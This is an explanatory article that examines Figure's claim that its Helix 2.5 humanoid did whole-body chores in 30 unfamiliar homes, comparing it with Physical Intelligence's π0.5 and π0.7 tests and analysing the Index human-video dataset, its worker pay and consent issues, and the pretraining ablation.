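Figure presents the 30-home test as the first demonstration at this scale of a humanoid transferring whole-body behaviour to new surroundings without further training, 智东西 reports. Almost 17 months earlier, wheeled robots from Physical Intelligence had cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were new to them. For more than twenty years, robot vacuums have worked in homes their makers never visited. Figure's claim to be first therefore depends on the qualifiers "humanoid", "whole-body" and "at this scale".

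### What whole-body work means

In whole-body work, a robot uses its legs, torso, head and arms together in the same action. Most housework of this kind is loco-manipulation, which means walking and handling objects as one coordinated activity. It usually also requires two hands, as in folding a towel, and active perception, which PyTorchKR describes as moving the body to see an object better. A robot uses active perception when it crouches to look for a toy under the coffee table.

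An arm bolted to a table needs much less of this. Its base never moves, so a given set of joint angles always brings the gripper to the same point, and it doesn't have to fetch things from across the room. A wheeled base extends the arm's reach to the whole floor and is simple to control. π0.5, Physical Intelligence's model from April 2025, describes the base's motion with three numbers, two for its speed across the floor and one for turning. A full command, which also covers two arms, their grippers and a lift that raises the torso, has only 18 or 19 numbers.

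A humanoid also has to stay upright. Earlier humanoids could jump and dance, but according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, Figure argues that engineers mostly planned those movements in advance, and that they fail if an object shifts. A duvet shifts all the time, and it pulls back. If a robot stands still and pulls on something, it tips over when

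*F* × *h* > *m* × *g* × *d*

Here *F* is the force of the pull, *h* the height of the hands, *m* the robot's mass and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. *d* is the horizontal distance from the robot's centre of mass to the front edge of its feet. For a 61 kg robot with its hands 70 cm above the floor and *d* at 10 cm, the limit is about 85 newtons, roughly the weight of a 9 kg suitcase. A wheeled robot of the same mass, with wheels 30 cm in front of its centre of mass, could pull three times as hard. The distances are illustrative, and a humanoid can exceed the limit by leaning back or taking a step, but the policy then has to control its legs as part of the pull.

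### Making a bed on legs and on wheels

智东西 reports that in Figure's video, the robot placed the pillows, spread the duvet and then tidied the corners hanging over the edge of the bed. To place a pillow, a humanoid leans over the mattress holding it at arm's length, which shifts the robot's weight towards its toes. It then pulls a corner of the duvet towards the head of the bed. If the corner has to move further than the robot can reach, the robot must walk along the bed without letting go.

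The other corner is out of reach, so the robot has to walk round to the far side. An arm fixed beside the bed could do perhaps half of this job. From the far side the bed looks different, and the first pull has changed the shape of the duvet. Pulling the second corner can also drag the first out of position, and then the robot has to go back.

Legs and a flexible torso help most in tight spaces. A humanoid can sidestep between the bed and the wardrobe, then bend at the hips to reach the middle of the mattress. Russ Tedrake of the Toyota Research Institute, which works with Boston Dynamics on the humanoid Atlas, argues that a main attraction of humanoids is that they can do many tasks "directly in existing environments". However, a humanoid can fall over and has more joints to control.

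Wheeled robots can make beds too. π0.5 made beds and picked clothes up off the floor using a robot with a base that could roll in any direction and a torso that moved up and down. Legs would have a clearer advantage on stairs, but none of Figure's three chores required the robot to climb them. The test provides evidence that a humanoid can do this work in ordinary homes, but little about whether the work requires one. Answering that would require testing both kinds of robot in the same bedrooms, including cramped ones.

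### Physical Intelligence's test in three homes

Before π0.5, robots had performed learned tasks in new places, but the tasks were simple. According to Physical Intelligence, most took less than a minute, and success rates were often low. The company wanted to know whether a robot could manage longer jobs, such as clearing all the dishes from a counter.

Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on about 400 hours of wheeled robots doing housework in about 100 homes, along with much more data of other kinds, including recordings of fixed arms in homes and laboratories, and images and text from the web. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than wheeled robots doing housework. A single network handled every chore, whereas Helix 2.5 needed a separate policy for each. Given an instruction such as "clean the bedroom", π0.5 first wrote out the next step in words,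 perhaps "pick up the pillow", and then computed the movements one second at a time.

For the main test, Physical Intelligence took the robots to three real homes. The robots put dishes in the sink, an item in a drawer and clothing in a laundry basket. As in Figure's test, they had trained on the chores elsewhere, but the homes and objects were new to them. The company reports average scores over ten trials of each chore in each home, or about 90 trials in total. Many trials took two to five minutes.

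The robot earned points for each step. With four dishes, for example, it could earn up to eight points, one for picking up each dish and one for putting it in the sink. Physical Intelligence reports that π0.5 succeeded consistently in all three homes, and presents the scores in a chart. The company also showed longer cleaning jobs of 10 to 15 minutes, and bed-making in new homes, but it scored bed-making only in mock bedrooms it had built for testing.

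Many of the failures depended on the home. The robot repeatedly had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and some cabinets were physically hard for it to open. Sometimes its arm blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe. It also sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away.

Three homes are too few to tell how common such difficulties are. If one home in ten has a feature that makes the robot fail completely, a random sample of three homes would include none of these homes 73% of the time (0.9³), while a sample of 30 would include none only 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). This difference is the strongest argument for taking the phrase "at this scale" seriously, although Figure's homes were probably not a random sample.

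### How many training homes the robot needed

Physical Intelligence also measured how the number of homes in the training data affected the results. It trained versions of π0.5 on wheeled-robot recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, then tested each version on four chores in mock homes that were not in its training data. Every version trained for the same number of steps on the same number of distinct examples, so adding locations increased the variety of the data but not the amount.

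Average performance generally improved with the number of training locations. For comparison, the company trained another version on recordings from the test homes. The version trained in 104 other locations did about as well on these chores without any data from those homes.

That result depended on a broad first stage of training as well as on varied housework recordings. When Physical Intelligence left out the data from other robots and other sources, performance fell sharply, even for a version that had trained in the test homes.

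Helix 2.5 likewise matched a Helix 02 policy that had been trained where it worked, according to 爱范儿, but Physical Intelligence's comparison is more direct because it used the same kind of model throughout. 腾讯科技 also does not report how many places Figure recorded its task-specific data in. If there were only two or three, the robot's preparation for new homes must have come mostly from human video, while a hundred would make Figure's method look much more like Physical Intelligence's.

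A separate experiment tested π0.5 on new categories of object, which Figure's test did not include. The robot had to pick out one of five objects by name and put it in a drawer. The objects included a funnel, a pill bottle and safety goggles, all of kinds absent from the robot training data. The full π0.5 succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 74% for a version trained without web data, according to Physical Intelligence's post on the model. Helix 2.5 had no web data in its pretraining. It may have learned about such objects from human video instead, but folding towels and making beds would not show whether it had.

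### π0.7 and unfamiliar instructions

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026) reports tests of a newer Physical Intelligence model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. The robot was tested on 14 scenarios, each a sequence of three to six instructions, which involved tidying and rearranging objects, using furniture and cleaning up spills. The score was the percentage of instructions it followed correctly. The π0.7 model did much better than π0.5, and the researchers describe its success rate as high.

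This test covered fewer places than Figure's but a wider variety of work, and it used one model with no fine-tuning for individual chores. But its instructions divided each job into steps, while Helix 2.5 had to move from one toy to the next without anyone naming the next toy.

Ai and colleagues also tried tasks for which they had deliberately collected no robot data, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. At first a person talked the robot through the task. The researchers used those spoken instructions to train a model to give the instructions, so the robot could work alone. They reported success rates of 60% to 80% for new tasks and for familiar tasks on a robot that had never done them, and often above 90% for other familiar tasks. These rates do not come from the six unfamiliar rooms, so they are hard to compare with Figure's 56%.

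The researchers caution that they cannot be sure which tasks are really new to their model, because its training data is so large and varied. A similar movement may appear in the data under another label or as part of another job. The same caution applies to Helix 2.5.

### Other humanoids doing housework

Other groups have also had humanoids do chores. In *DemoHLM* (2025), researchers from Peking University and the company BeingBeyond still described humanoid loco-manipulation (moving around while handling objects) as underexplored. They taught a Unitree G1, a humanoid that many laboratories use, ten tasks from a single simulated demonstration of each, and varied the positions of objects in the real-world tests. By August 2026, *ω-0* (2026) had reported tests of a real humanoid on 11 household tasks, including cleaning and handling laundry, with the learned policy in control throughout.

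Two papers that followed soon after Figure's announcement each tested a G1, with ten trials per task. *λ0* (2026) covered four tasks and reported an average success rate of 62.5%. It tested generalization with objects that had appeared in human demonstrations but not in the robot's own, which is close to what Figure hopes to achieve with human video. *CHAMP* (2026) covered seven real-world tasks, including making a bed.

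That comes to 40 trials for the policy in *λ0* and 70 for the one in *CHAMP*, against 420 for Helix 2.5, so Figure's test was large in trials as well as homes. Academic groups may find 30 rented homes hard to afford, but they routinely test several competing methods on the same tasks, which makes it easier to tell how much a new method improves on older ones.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

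The three tests in unfamiliar homes differ in almost every respect that affects a score:

| | Helix 2.5 | π0.5 | π0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Humanoid | Two arms on a wheeled base | Arms with grippers, no legs |
| Unfamiliar places | 30 homes | 3 homes | 4 kitchens and 2 bedrooms |
| Chores | Toys, towels, beds | Dishes, drawer, laundry | 14 sequences of kitchen and bedroom instructions |
| Trained on the chores? | Yes, one policy per chore | Yes, one policy for all | Partly, with no fine-tuning per chore |
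| What the score measures | Share of trials with the whole chore finished | Average share of points for completed steps | Share of instructions followed |
| Result | 56% | Consistent success, with scores in a chart | High success, with scores in a chart |

The scoring rule alone can make a large difference. *λ0* reports that its robot completed 62.5% of trials, but that its average progress through the tasks in those same trials was 80.4%. A robot that puts three of four dishes in the sink and drops the fourth on the way would score seven points out of eight, or 88%, under π0.5's rules, but would fail the trial under Figure's.

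But partial credit does not always produce the higher score. For beds, Physical Intelligence gave one point for covering the sheets with the blanket, one for each pillow at the head of the bed, and two more if the blanket and pillows were very neat. A moderately neat bed would earn three points out of five, or 60%, but might well pass Figure's test and count as a complete success.

The companies also treated interrupted trials differently. Physical Intelligence excluded some trials that it had cancelled because of robot failures, time limits or other causes. Figure counted timeouts and safety interventions as failures. If, for example, 61 of Helix 2.5's 183 failures were timeouts or safety interventions, excluding them would raise its success rate from 56% to 66%.

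π0.7's score hides another difference, because following an instruction is a smaller achievement than finishing a chore. A robot that follows 90% of instructions would complete all five steps of a five-step job only about 59% of the time, if the steps were independent. A score of 90% on one test and 56% on the other could thus reflect similar reliability.

Even with identical scoring, the results would depend on the whole robot, not just its policy. Hands with fingers may hold a duvet better than a two-jawed gripper, and a robot's body can carry out a policy's good commands badly. *LocoManiLab* (2026) addressed this by comparing 12 policies under one shared whole-body controller, the software that turns a policy's commands into coordinated movement. It then ran two of the policies with five controllers to measure how much the controller mattered. Much of this benchmark takes place in simulated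 homes, which are easier to reproduce exactly than 30 rentals. The nearest equivalent in real homes would be for Figure and Physical Intelligence to run their robots in the same rooms, with the same objects and rules.

### How much of "first" holds up

Physical Intelligence's π0.5 had robots doing long household chores in unfamiliar homes before Figure did. Physical Intelligence claimed that π0.5 was, "to our knowledge", the first system to do this among those that learn the whole path from camera images to movement. Figure's first Helix had already handled objects it hadn't seen in training, but with only the upper body, and the robots in Figure's navigation experiment had walked without handling anything.

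The 30-home test combined these abilities. Adcock said the aim was for a humanoid to enter an unfamiliar home and work there "with its whole body, on its own". None of the earlier tests described here did this in anything like 30 homes, so Figure's narrowly worded claim is plausible. The phrase "at this scale" also makes the claim hard to disprove, since a rival's success in five homes would not contradict it. A broader claim, that no humanoid had ever done whole-body chores in a home it had not trained in, would need much stronger evidence, because a single earlier test, however small, would refute it.

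## Index, Figure's dataset of filmed human work

Figure pretrained Helix 2.5 on Index alone, whereas Physical Intelligence mixed several kinds of data. People film the videos in Index while they cook, clean or do their jobs, and Figure pays them through an app also called Index.

### Why robotics has no equivalent of internet text

Developers trained language models on the vast amount of text that people had already written for other reasons. Robot developers have no comparable source of data. When Figure announced Project Go-Big, its first large effort to collect human video, it said there was no "YouTube for robot behaviors".

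YouTube has plenty of videos of people folding laundry, but the camera is usually across the room, the dull parts are cut, and the hands are small or hidden. The videos also lack the movement commands that imitation learning needs. Teleoperation provides these, but each hour of data takes an operator and a robot at least an hour to collect.

Egocentric video has no robot commands, but the camera is close to where a humanoid's head camera would be, and it shows the hands at close range. *EgoDex* (2025) introduced 829 hours of such video covering 194 tabletop tasks. It calls this kind of data "passively scalable", meaning that people can record it while doing things they would do anyway, without a robot.

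Human video is also cheaper per hour than robot data. In China, data recorded with portable equipment sells for about 100 to 300 yuan an hour and teleoperated robot data for 500 to 1,000, according to 易's investigation of the trade, *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (2026). But human video may not be cheaper for the same benefit. *HumanNet* (2026), which presents a million hours of human video, reports that further training on 1,000 hours of egocentric video beat further training on 100 hours of robot data. At the Chinese prices, the 1,000 hours of video would cost at least as much as the robot data, and up to six times as much. A company that collects its own video can pay much less than the market price, which is one reason to build an app.

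### From Brookfield's buildings to an app

Figure first planned to collect video of people through a partnership with Brookfield, which it announced in September 2025. Brookfield is an asset manager with more than 100,000 homes, 500 million square feet of offices and 160 million square feet of warehouse space. Figure began recording people going about their day in Brookfield homes, and used this video for its navigation experiment.

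Walking was a sensible place to start because the network only had to output how fast to move across the floor and how fast to turn, and the camera's motion in a video shows most of that. Folding a towel requires far more detailed commands for the arms and every finger.

Figure also tried buying video, but vendors could not meet its needs for volume, variety or quality, according to its *Introducing Index*. By February 2026, the company planned to spend at least $100 million on data that year, according to TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock says Figure 4 will be the 'iPhone one moment'* (2026). In the spring, it quietly released an app to test whether it could collect video directly from the public. Four months later, in late August, it renamed the app Index, launched it publicly, and committed more than $1 billion to data and computing power over the following year. Figure did not disclose how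 much of this would go to the people filming.

Figure presented Helix 2.5 about three weeks after announcing that investment, so most of the video behind the model probably came from the four months of quiet testing. The investment is therefore unlikely to have caused the improvement in the robot's success rate, although Koetsier (2026), in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, credits it with raising the rate within a month.

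### How big Index is

Figure published its first totals at the launch. Koetsier reported newer totals in September, and 易 reports the totals Adcock gave at a company meeting that was made public in October.

| | Launch (August) | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos uploaded | 16 million | | 37.5 million |
| App downloads | 264,000 | | Over 1.26 million |
| Countries | 108 | | 112 |
| Weekly users | 44,000 | 115,000 | |
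| Video uploaded each second | 30 minutes | 35 minutes | |

Uploads of 30 minutes of video per second add up to 43,200 hours a day. At that rate, they match the first Helix's 500 hours of training data in about 17 minutes.

Weekly users more than doubled between August and September, but the upload rate rose by only a sixth, so average uploads per user fell from about seven hours a week to three. Perhaps many newcomers tried the app once or twice, while a smaller group treated it as regular work. By launch, Figure had paid contributors $15 million.

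The usefulness of the footage depends on its variety as well as its volume. For every 1,000 hours collected, Figure counts 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects that people handled and 116 environments. The tasks include changing a car's oil, clearing restaurant tables and cleaning out cat litter. At seven hours a week per person, 1,000 hours is about a week's video from 145 people, so 116 environments would be consistent with most people each filming in one place of their own.

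These counts cannot be summed across batches. A second 1,000 hours would add mostly new kitchens but repeat many of the same tasks, such as washing dishes. Figure also does not define a "unique" task. The count of 373 is less impressive if folding a shirt and folding a towel are separate tasks than if both count as laundry.

### From upload to training data

Every video goes through five stages before Figure uses it. Suppose a woman films herself folding laundry and selects laundry as her task in the app.

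**Filtering.** Automated filters check each clip's technical, visual and semantic quality. Figure does not list the criteria, but a damaged file would presumably fail the technical check, and footage of a dark room the visual one. A clip in which the person filming mostly looks at the television might fail the semantic check.

**Fraud review.** Human analysts then audit samples of users' uploads for deliberate attempts to fool the filters. Paying for video creates an incentive to cheat, for instance by refolding one shirt for an hour or filming someone else's clip on a screen. Looking at a person's uploads together helps, because forty clips of the same shirt are suspicious even if each one looks innocent.

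**Deduplication.** A neural network converts each segment of the video into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar segments. Figure discards a segment if its embedding is too close to that of one it has already accepted. It has not published its measure of closeness, but a common choice for two embeddings *u* and *v* is cosine similarity:

*u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

This equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and is near 0 when they are unrelated. If the woman films the same towels on the same table the next day, Figure may reject the second clip. Li Zhongyu, a robotics researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, explained to 易 that 100,000 repetitions of one video add hardly any useful information, however many hours they total. It is hard to decide where to set the threshold, because two clips may look almost identical except that in one a sleeve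 slips and the woman catches it. A robot could learn more from that moment than from the rest of the video.

**Rebalancing.** Far more people can film laundry than an oil change, so Figure sets quotas for tasks. It considers how well each clip matches the task its maker selected. It also groups clips by their embeddings to capture differences that the task names miss. For example, clips of fitted sheets might form their own group within laundry, and Figure could then keep enough of them. Quotas may help explain why the three chores in the 30-home test had such small shares of the pretraining data.

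**Annotation.** Finally, Figure generates captions at several levels of detail. The whole clip might be captioned "fold the laundry", a part of it "fold the blue shirt", and a few seconds "tuck in the left sleeve". Such captions can link the movements on screen to worded instructions. Rick Zhuang, who works on models of the physical world at Nvidia, told Shao that reliable labels are especially hard to produce when hands move subtly or one action runs into the next (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*).

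### What the camera misses

Software can estimate where the woman's hands were in each frame of the finished clip, and those positions can stand in for the missing robot commands. The clip contains much less information about how hard she pinched the cloth.

易 describes a seamstress who feels with her fingertips whether two layers of fabric line up and adjusts her pressure as she sews. A camera on her head records her hands but not the pressure or the feel of the fabric. Plain video therefore lacks the kind of readings that Figure 03's fingertip sensors provide, so the robot has to learn to use its sense of touch from other data.

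Shao reports that the back of the hand often hides the fingertips in video shot from above, so developers ask for video from the wrist to see exactly when a hand touches an object. Memories.ai, a San Francisco start-up that sells training video, makes a camera that weighs less than 45 grams and can be worn on the head, chest or wrist. Using two together helps to estimate depth. Koetsier writes in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Bet* that Index contributors often use body cameras and sensors, but Figure's launch post describes only video.

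Richer recordings are possible, but they require more storage and equipment. *Xperience-10M*, a dataset of 10,000 hours, combines six video streams with sound, depth and motion capture of the hands and body. It takes up about a petabyte, or 100 gigabytes per hour. If Index's contributors recorded this way, the dataset would grow by more than four petabytes a day, and few of them would own the equipment. The listed sensors for *Xperience-10M* do not include touch.

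### Uploaded hours and training hours

易 explains that data companies can count the same work in three ways: the hours people film, the hours the platform approves, and the hours the customer accepts. When 易 tried a Chinese filming app for half an hour, doing chores such as wiping tables, the platform approved just over 20 minutes.

For Index, the equivalent counts would be the hours uploaded, the hours that pass all five stages, and the hours that Figure trains on. The launch post and Adcock's October totals cover only uploads. The training set could be much smaller, especially because deduplication should reject a growing share of clips as the collection fills up with ordinary kitchens.

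This makes it hard to rank Index against its rivals, although Figure calls it the largest useful dataset for training robots:

| Collection | Hours of video | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Index | About 1.3 million per 30 days, at the launch rate | Uploaded |
| Memories.ai | Over 1 million in its platform's first month | Recorded |
| *HumanNet* | 1 million | In the collection |
| Nvidia's GR00T 2 | Over 400,000 | Used in pretraining |
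| *Xperience-10M* | 10,000 | In the collection, with depth and motion capture |

Nvidia's number is the most informative of these about training. The company released GR00T 2, a general-purpose robot model, on 9 November 2026, after pretraining it on human video, teleoperation and demonstrations with hand-held grippers. In a test of 72 tasks, the robot's average progress rose from 50% to 70% as Nvidia increased the human video from none to the full amount, 易 reports. Index users upload 400,000 hours in little more than nine days, but Figure has not necessarily trained on more video than Nvidia.

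Index's lead in collection may not last either. Memories.ai was gathering video almost as fast in its first month and hopes to pass 10 million hours by March 2027. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours in two years, with help from up to 600,000 people.

Figure does not share Index, but academic groups have released datasets of their own. *EgoVerse* (Punamiya et al., 2026), for example, presents a dataset and platform meant to make research on human video reproducible.

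### What the people filming earn

Figure's launch post gives the $15 million total but no hourly rate. If uploads had run at the launch rate for all four months of testing, people would have uploaded about 5.2 million hours and earned about $2.90 for each. That is a rough minimum, because uploads presumably began much more slowly, which would make the real average higher. The average also covers 108 countries, and a rate that is attractive in one may be far below the minimum wage in another.

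Pay elsewhere in the trade is low by rich-country standards. Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, a 25-year-old housewife in India, earns just over $2 an hour filming herself slicing mangoes with a smartphone strapped to her head, according to Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026). The seamstress in 易's article gets an extra 10 yuan (about $1.40) for each hour she sews with a camera on her head.

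Advertised rates can also mislead. The app that 易 tried offers up to 45 yuan an hour, but the base rate is 20 yuan and the rest is a bonus that depends on how many approved hours a person films that day. Renting the camera costs 19 to 39 yuan a day, so at the base rate a person would need one or two approved hours to cover the rental.

### Consent and privacy

People who download an app and film their own kitchens choose more freely than workers whose employer hands out the cameras. Many workers in Indian factories did not fully understand how companies would use the recordings, or that the factories could sell them, according to GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*, a summary of a Guardian investigation. The factories received payment for taking part.

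As far as the summary shows, these workers were not filming for Index. But Figure also collects video in factories, warehouses, restaurants and offices, where the same pressure could arise. Its launch post does not explain how it makes sure workers agree freely.

Shao notes that such recordings can also capture coworkers and passers-by. Figure suggests serving guests at a local café as one activity to film, which could mean recording guests who have not downloaded the app. At home, a head camera records whatever its wearer looks at, which could include children, a bank letter on the table or the medicine in the bathroom cabinet.

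Index also lets customers book someone to do their chores, and 智东西's *Figure正式发布Index* (2026) reports that this person films the work. Flatmates or visiting friends may not have agreed to be filmed, even if the customer did. Figure's launch post does not mention blurring faces, getting permission from bystanders or deleting videos on request. Deletion would be only a partial remedy, since it would not remove a video's influence from a network already trained on it.

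### Training a replacement

Figure says in its launch post that people now come to clean customers' homes, but "eventually, a robot will do everything for you". Cleaners who film for Index are therefore helping to build a robot meant to do their job.

Some people in the same position elsewhere know this and accept it. Sushmitha, a tailor with a cloth shop in a Bengaluru market, wore a recording headband for about a week. She said in Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026) that the company had warned her a robot might one day take over her work. She agreed because the company paid her for work she was doing anyway. Sriramyachandra gives a similar reason for filming housework, which usually earns nothing. "Who else will give you 250 rupees an hour just for doing housework?" she asked in an interview carried in Hürriyet Daily News' *The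 Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs*.

Manish Agarwal, who runs a data company in Bengaluru, denies that robots will steal jobs and expects people to work alongside them. "A welder in India could be managing a welder-robot in Prague," he told AFP (2026). That could be a good job for the welder in India, but if one person can manage several robots, there will be fewer of these jobs than the robots replace. The welder in Prague may not get one.

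Critics object to the terms on which workers are filmed as well as to the likely loss of jobs. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* compares the filming to AI companies' use of writers' and artists' work without consent. It cites an estimate that robotics labs may spend over $1.5 billion on 100 million to a billion hours of footage in three years, or roughly $1.50 to $15 an hour before any middleman takes a share. Workers are typically paid once for an hour of video that a company can reuse in every later model. Factory workers also fear surveillance and have little legal protection, according to DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026).

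People's willingness to film is good evidence that the money is worth having, but weak evidence that the arrangement is good for workers as a group. At launch, the average weekly user supplied about one 44,000th of Index's new video. A cleaner who refused would lose the pay and delay the robot by less than a minute a week, so it can make sense for each cleaner to accept even if they would all be better off if everyone refused. Collective bargaining might solve this problem, for example by securing payments each time a company reuses the footage, but it would be difficult to organize among strangers in 112 countries whose only connection is an app.

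## Whether training on human video explains the result

Before Helix 2.5 entered the 30 homes, it had trained on Index's video of people doing many kinds of work and on task-specific data for the three chores. According to 智东西, Figure wanted to know which of the two enabled the robot to cope with unfamiliar homes, so it trained another policy for each chore on the task-specific data alone. These policies completed 8% of their trials, compared with 56% for the policies also trained on Index. Figure concluded that pretraining on human video was a major reason for the robot's success.

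The experiment is strong evidence that Index helped, but much weaker evidence that human video is the best preparation for housework, because the policies used for comparison had no pretraining.

### The training recipe

Helix 2.5 went from random weights to pretraining on Index alone, and then to fine-tuning for each chore.

A network with random weights can't tell a towel from a table. Training has to build up its ability to recognize objects, beginning with edges and textures. Helix 02 started with a vision-language model that already recognized objects, so it only had to learn movement from robot data, as 极客公园 explains.

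| | Helix 02 | Helix 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | From a ready-made vision-language model | Random |
| Broad training | Images and text from the internet | Index |
| Task-specific data | From the place where the robot would work | From places other than the test homes |

When Figure gave up the ready-made model, it lost a lot of knowledge that it could have had with little effort. The internet has pictures of far more objects than people are likely to handle on camera, and text that explains what those objects are for. Index includes captions, according to Figure's launch post, so the base network may have learned some language, but only from descriptions of everyday work.

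In return, Figure got an experiment that is easier to interpret. If Helix 2.5 had started from a vision-language model, its skill with an unfamiliar duvet could have come from internet photos of bedrooms or from video of people making beds, but it started from random weights, which rules out the photos.

### From a person's hands to a robot's joints

Human video doesn't include movement commands for a robot, so researchers often estimate the person's movements and convert them into movements the robot could make.

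Suppose a man folds a towel with a camera on his head. Software first locates his wrists and finger joints in each frame. The camera moves with his head, making a hand resting on the table seem to slide whenever he looks up, so the software estimates the camera's motion and corrects for it. The camera's path also shows where he walked.

The next step, retargeting, is to find joint angles that would put the robot's fingertips where his were. One common method is to choose the joint angles θ that minimise

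Σᵢ ‖*f*ᵢ(θ) − *s* *x*ᵢ‖² + λ‖θ − θ′‖²

Here *x*ᵢ is the position of the man's *i*th fingertip relative to his wrist, and *f*ᵢ(θ) is where the robot's matching fingertip would be. The factor *s* adjusts for hand size. The second term keeps the motion smooth by penalising large changes from the previous frame's angles, θ′, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. If the estimated hand position is a centimetre off, the robot may still grab a pillow but could miss the corner of a towel.

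Even perfect retargeting would leave an embodiment gap, meaning differences between human and robot bodies that make it harder for a robot to learn from human video. To reach the middle of a wide bed, the man might put a knee on the mattress and lean on one hand. A 61 kg robot that copied him might topple, though it could get the same result by walking round the bed. His hands also look different from the robot's, so a network trained only on video of human hands may respond badly when a robot's hand comes into view.

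Some methods reduce the problem by copying less of the person's movement. Researchers can train a network to predict the next frames of a video, or where the hands will go in the picture, and teach it the joint commands later from robot data. From the video, it would learn what a half-folded towel looks like and what usually happens next, but not how a robot should move. Other researchers change how they record people. *RDT2*, for example, relied on a hand-held device. Such devices usually have a gripper like the robot's, so there are no finger movements to convert, but people have to work with the gripper instead of their own hands.

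Figure has disclosed only part of its method. According to its Helix 02 post, it used retargeting for System 0, the model's balance layer. In a 2025 experiment, it trained robots to navigate using only human video. The launch post doesn't mention estimating hand positions or converting them into joint angles for Index.

PyTorchKR and 腾讯科技 don't explain what the base network had to predict during pretraining either. It could have been human movements, future images, captions or a mixture. So the network may have learned from Index how to move, or mainly how to interpret what its cameras show, and the success rates don't show which.

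### Figure's argument step by step

Figure's case for Index has four steps:

1. For each chore, Figure trained two policies with the same architecture, task-specific data, optimisation method and hyperparameters, which are settings that engineers choose before training, such as how much to adjust the weights at each step.
2. It tested both policies under the same conditions.
3. The only difference was that one policy started from random weights and the other from weights pretrained on Index.
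4. The pretrained policies succeeded far more often, so the pretraining caused the gain.

腾讯科技 reports that Figure regards the gap as a direct measure of what Index contributed, because only one thing differed. This kind of experiment, called an ablation, is much better evidence about pretraining than a comparison with another company's robot, which would also have a different body, training data and test homes.

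The gap of 48 percentage points is too large to be luck. Its margin of error is about 5 points if the trials were independent and about 10 if results within each home were fairly similar (a ρ of 0.2). Success rates rose for all three chores, so a single botched training run is also an unlikely explanation. Figure also found that its networks' prediction error fell each time it doubled the amount of Index video, as expected if the video was responsible.

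The first step is less fair to the policies without pretraining than it looks, because identical settings may not suit both kinds of policy equally well. A network that starts from random weights often needs longer training and larger weight updates than one that only has to adapt what it has already learned. If Figure chose settings that suited the pretrained policies, it put the others at a disadvantage.

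Using the same architecture can have a similar effect. A network big enough to learn from Index might memorize a small set of towel recordings, whereas a smaller one might have handled new towels better. Figure could have made the comparison tougher by choosing the best size and settings for the policies without pretraining. That might have raised those policies' 8% somewhat, though probably not by close to 48 points.

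The gap also depends on the amount of task-specific data. The policy without pretraining would presumably have done better with ten times as many towel recordings, and Index would have made less difference. With only a handful, both policies might have failed almost every time. If Figure had repeated the experiment with several amounts of data, it could have estimated how many hours of towel recordings Index replaced. That estimate would be more useful than the 48-point gap for deciding whether to spend money on human video or on more recordings of each chore.

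Figure originally asked whether the ability came from Index or from the task-specific data, and the answer may be both. Task-specific data alone was enough for 8%. 腾讯科技 and PyTorchKR give no result for Index alone, but it could well be close to zero, since a network that has never trained on robot commands may not be able to control the robot's fingers. In that case, neither kind of data would be much use without the other, and it would make little sense to credit Index with 48 of the 56 points and the task-specific data with only 8.

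Even the policies trained without Index may have benefited from human data. If Helix 2.5 still uses System 0, those policies' balance came from training on recorded human motion. The experiment would then measure what Index added but understate the contribution of human data as a whole.

### What a stronger baseline would show

The policies without pretraining had to learn to interpret images from recordings of a single chore. If most of those recordings came from a few rooms, the network had little chance to learn to recognize a towel in different lighting. Pretraining on almost any large collection of images would have helped with this. Figure collects video of people at work because it also shows how they move and how objects respond, but a comparison with policies that started from random weights can't separate that benefit from the general benefit of training on many images.

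Other starting points could separate them:

| Starting point | What the comparison would test | Reported for the 30 homes? |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Whether Index helps at all | Yes |
| A vision-language model | Whether Index is better than internet images and text | No |
| A network pretrained on robot data | Whether human video is better than robot data | No |
| A network pretrained on still images from Index | Whether the movement in the videos matters | No |

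If policies starting from a vision-language model had completed 50% of the trials, Index's advantage over them would be only 6 points, and Figure could have got most of the benefit from an existing model. If they had completed 15%, the case for human video would be much stronger.

The first possibility is plausible. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model did chores in unfamiliar homes without training on a dataset like Index. But it ran on a wheeled robot, so its results can't show how well the same approach would have worked on Figure's humanoid.

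The robot-data comparison would also need a rule for what counts as an equal amount of data, because an hour of teleoperation costs more than an hour of video but may teach the robot more. For a company, the fairest test would probably spend the same amount of money on each kind.

### Whether the robot had rehearsed the chores

Index could have raised the success rate simply by including a lot of video of people making beds, folding towels and picking up toys. Figure responds that none of these chores made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data, so the three together made up at most 5.7%.

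However, 1.90% isn't especially low for a single task. Index contains 373 tasks per 1,000 hours collected, so the average task makes up about 0.27% of a batch that size. A chore at the 1.90% ceiling would be about seven times as common. That would be unsurprising for everyday housework, but it means the three chores may have been among the better-represented tasks.

Other tasks may also have served as practice. Folding a T-shirt and folding a towel both involve pinching an edge, spreading the cloth and smoothing it. Tidying toys consists mostly of picking things up and putting them in a container, which people also do when they unpack shopping or stock shelves. The network may therefore have had far more relevant practice than the 1.90% suggests.

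This doesn't undermine the claim that Index caused the gain, but it matters for predicting how much Index would help with other chores. If the gain in bed-making came mainly from videos of people making beds, Index would help less with a chore that few people film. It should help more widely if the gain came from videos of people handling thousands of different objects.

Figure could test this by removing every bed-making video from Index, pretraining the network again and repeating the bed trials. If the robot still made about 67% of the beds, its broader experience would be the better explanation. If its success rate fell close to the 11% it achieved without Index, the robot must have needed examples of the chore itself. Also removing videos of people folding sheets and blankets would show how much closely related practice matters.

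### Half the data and 30 times the range

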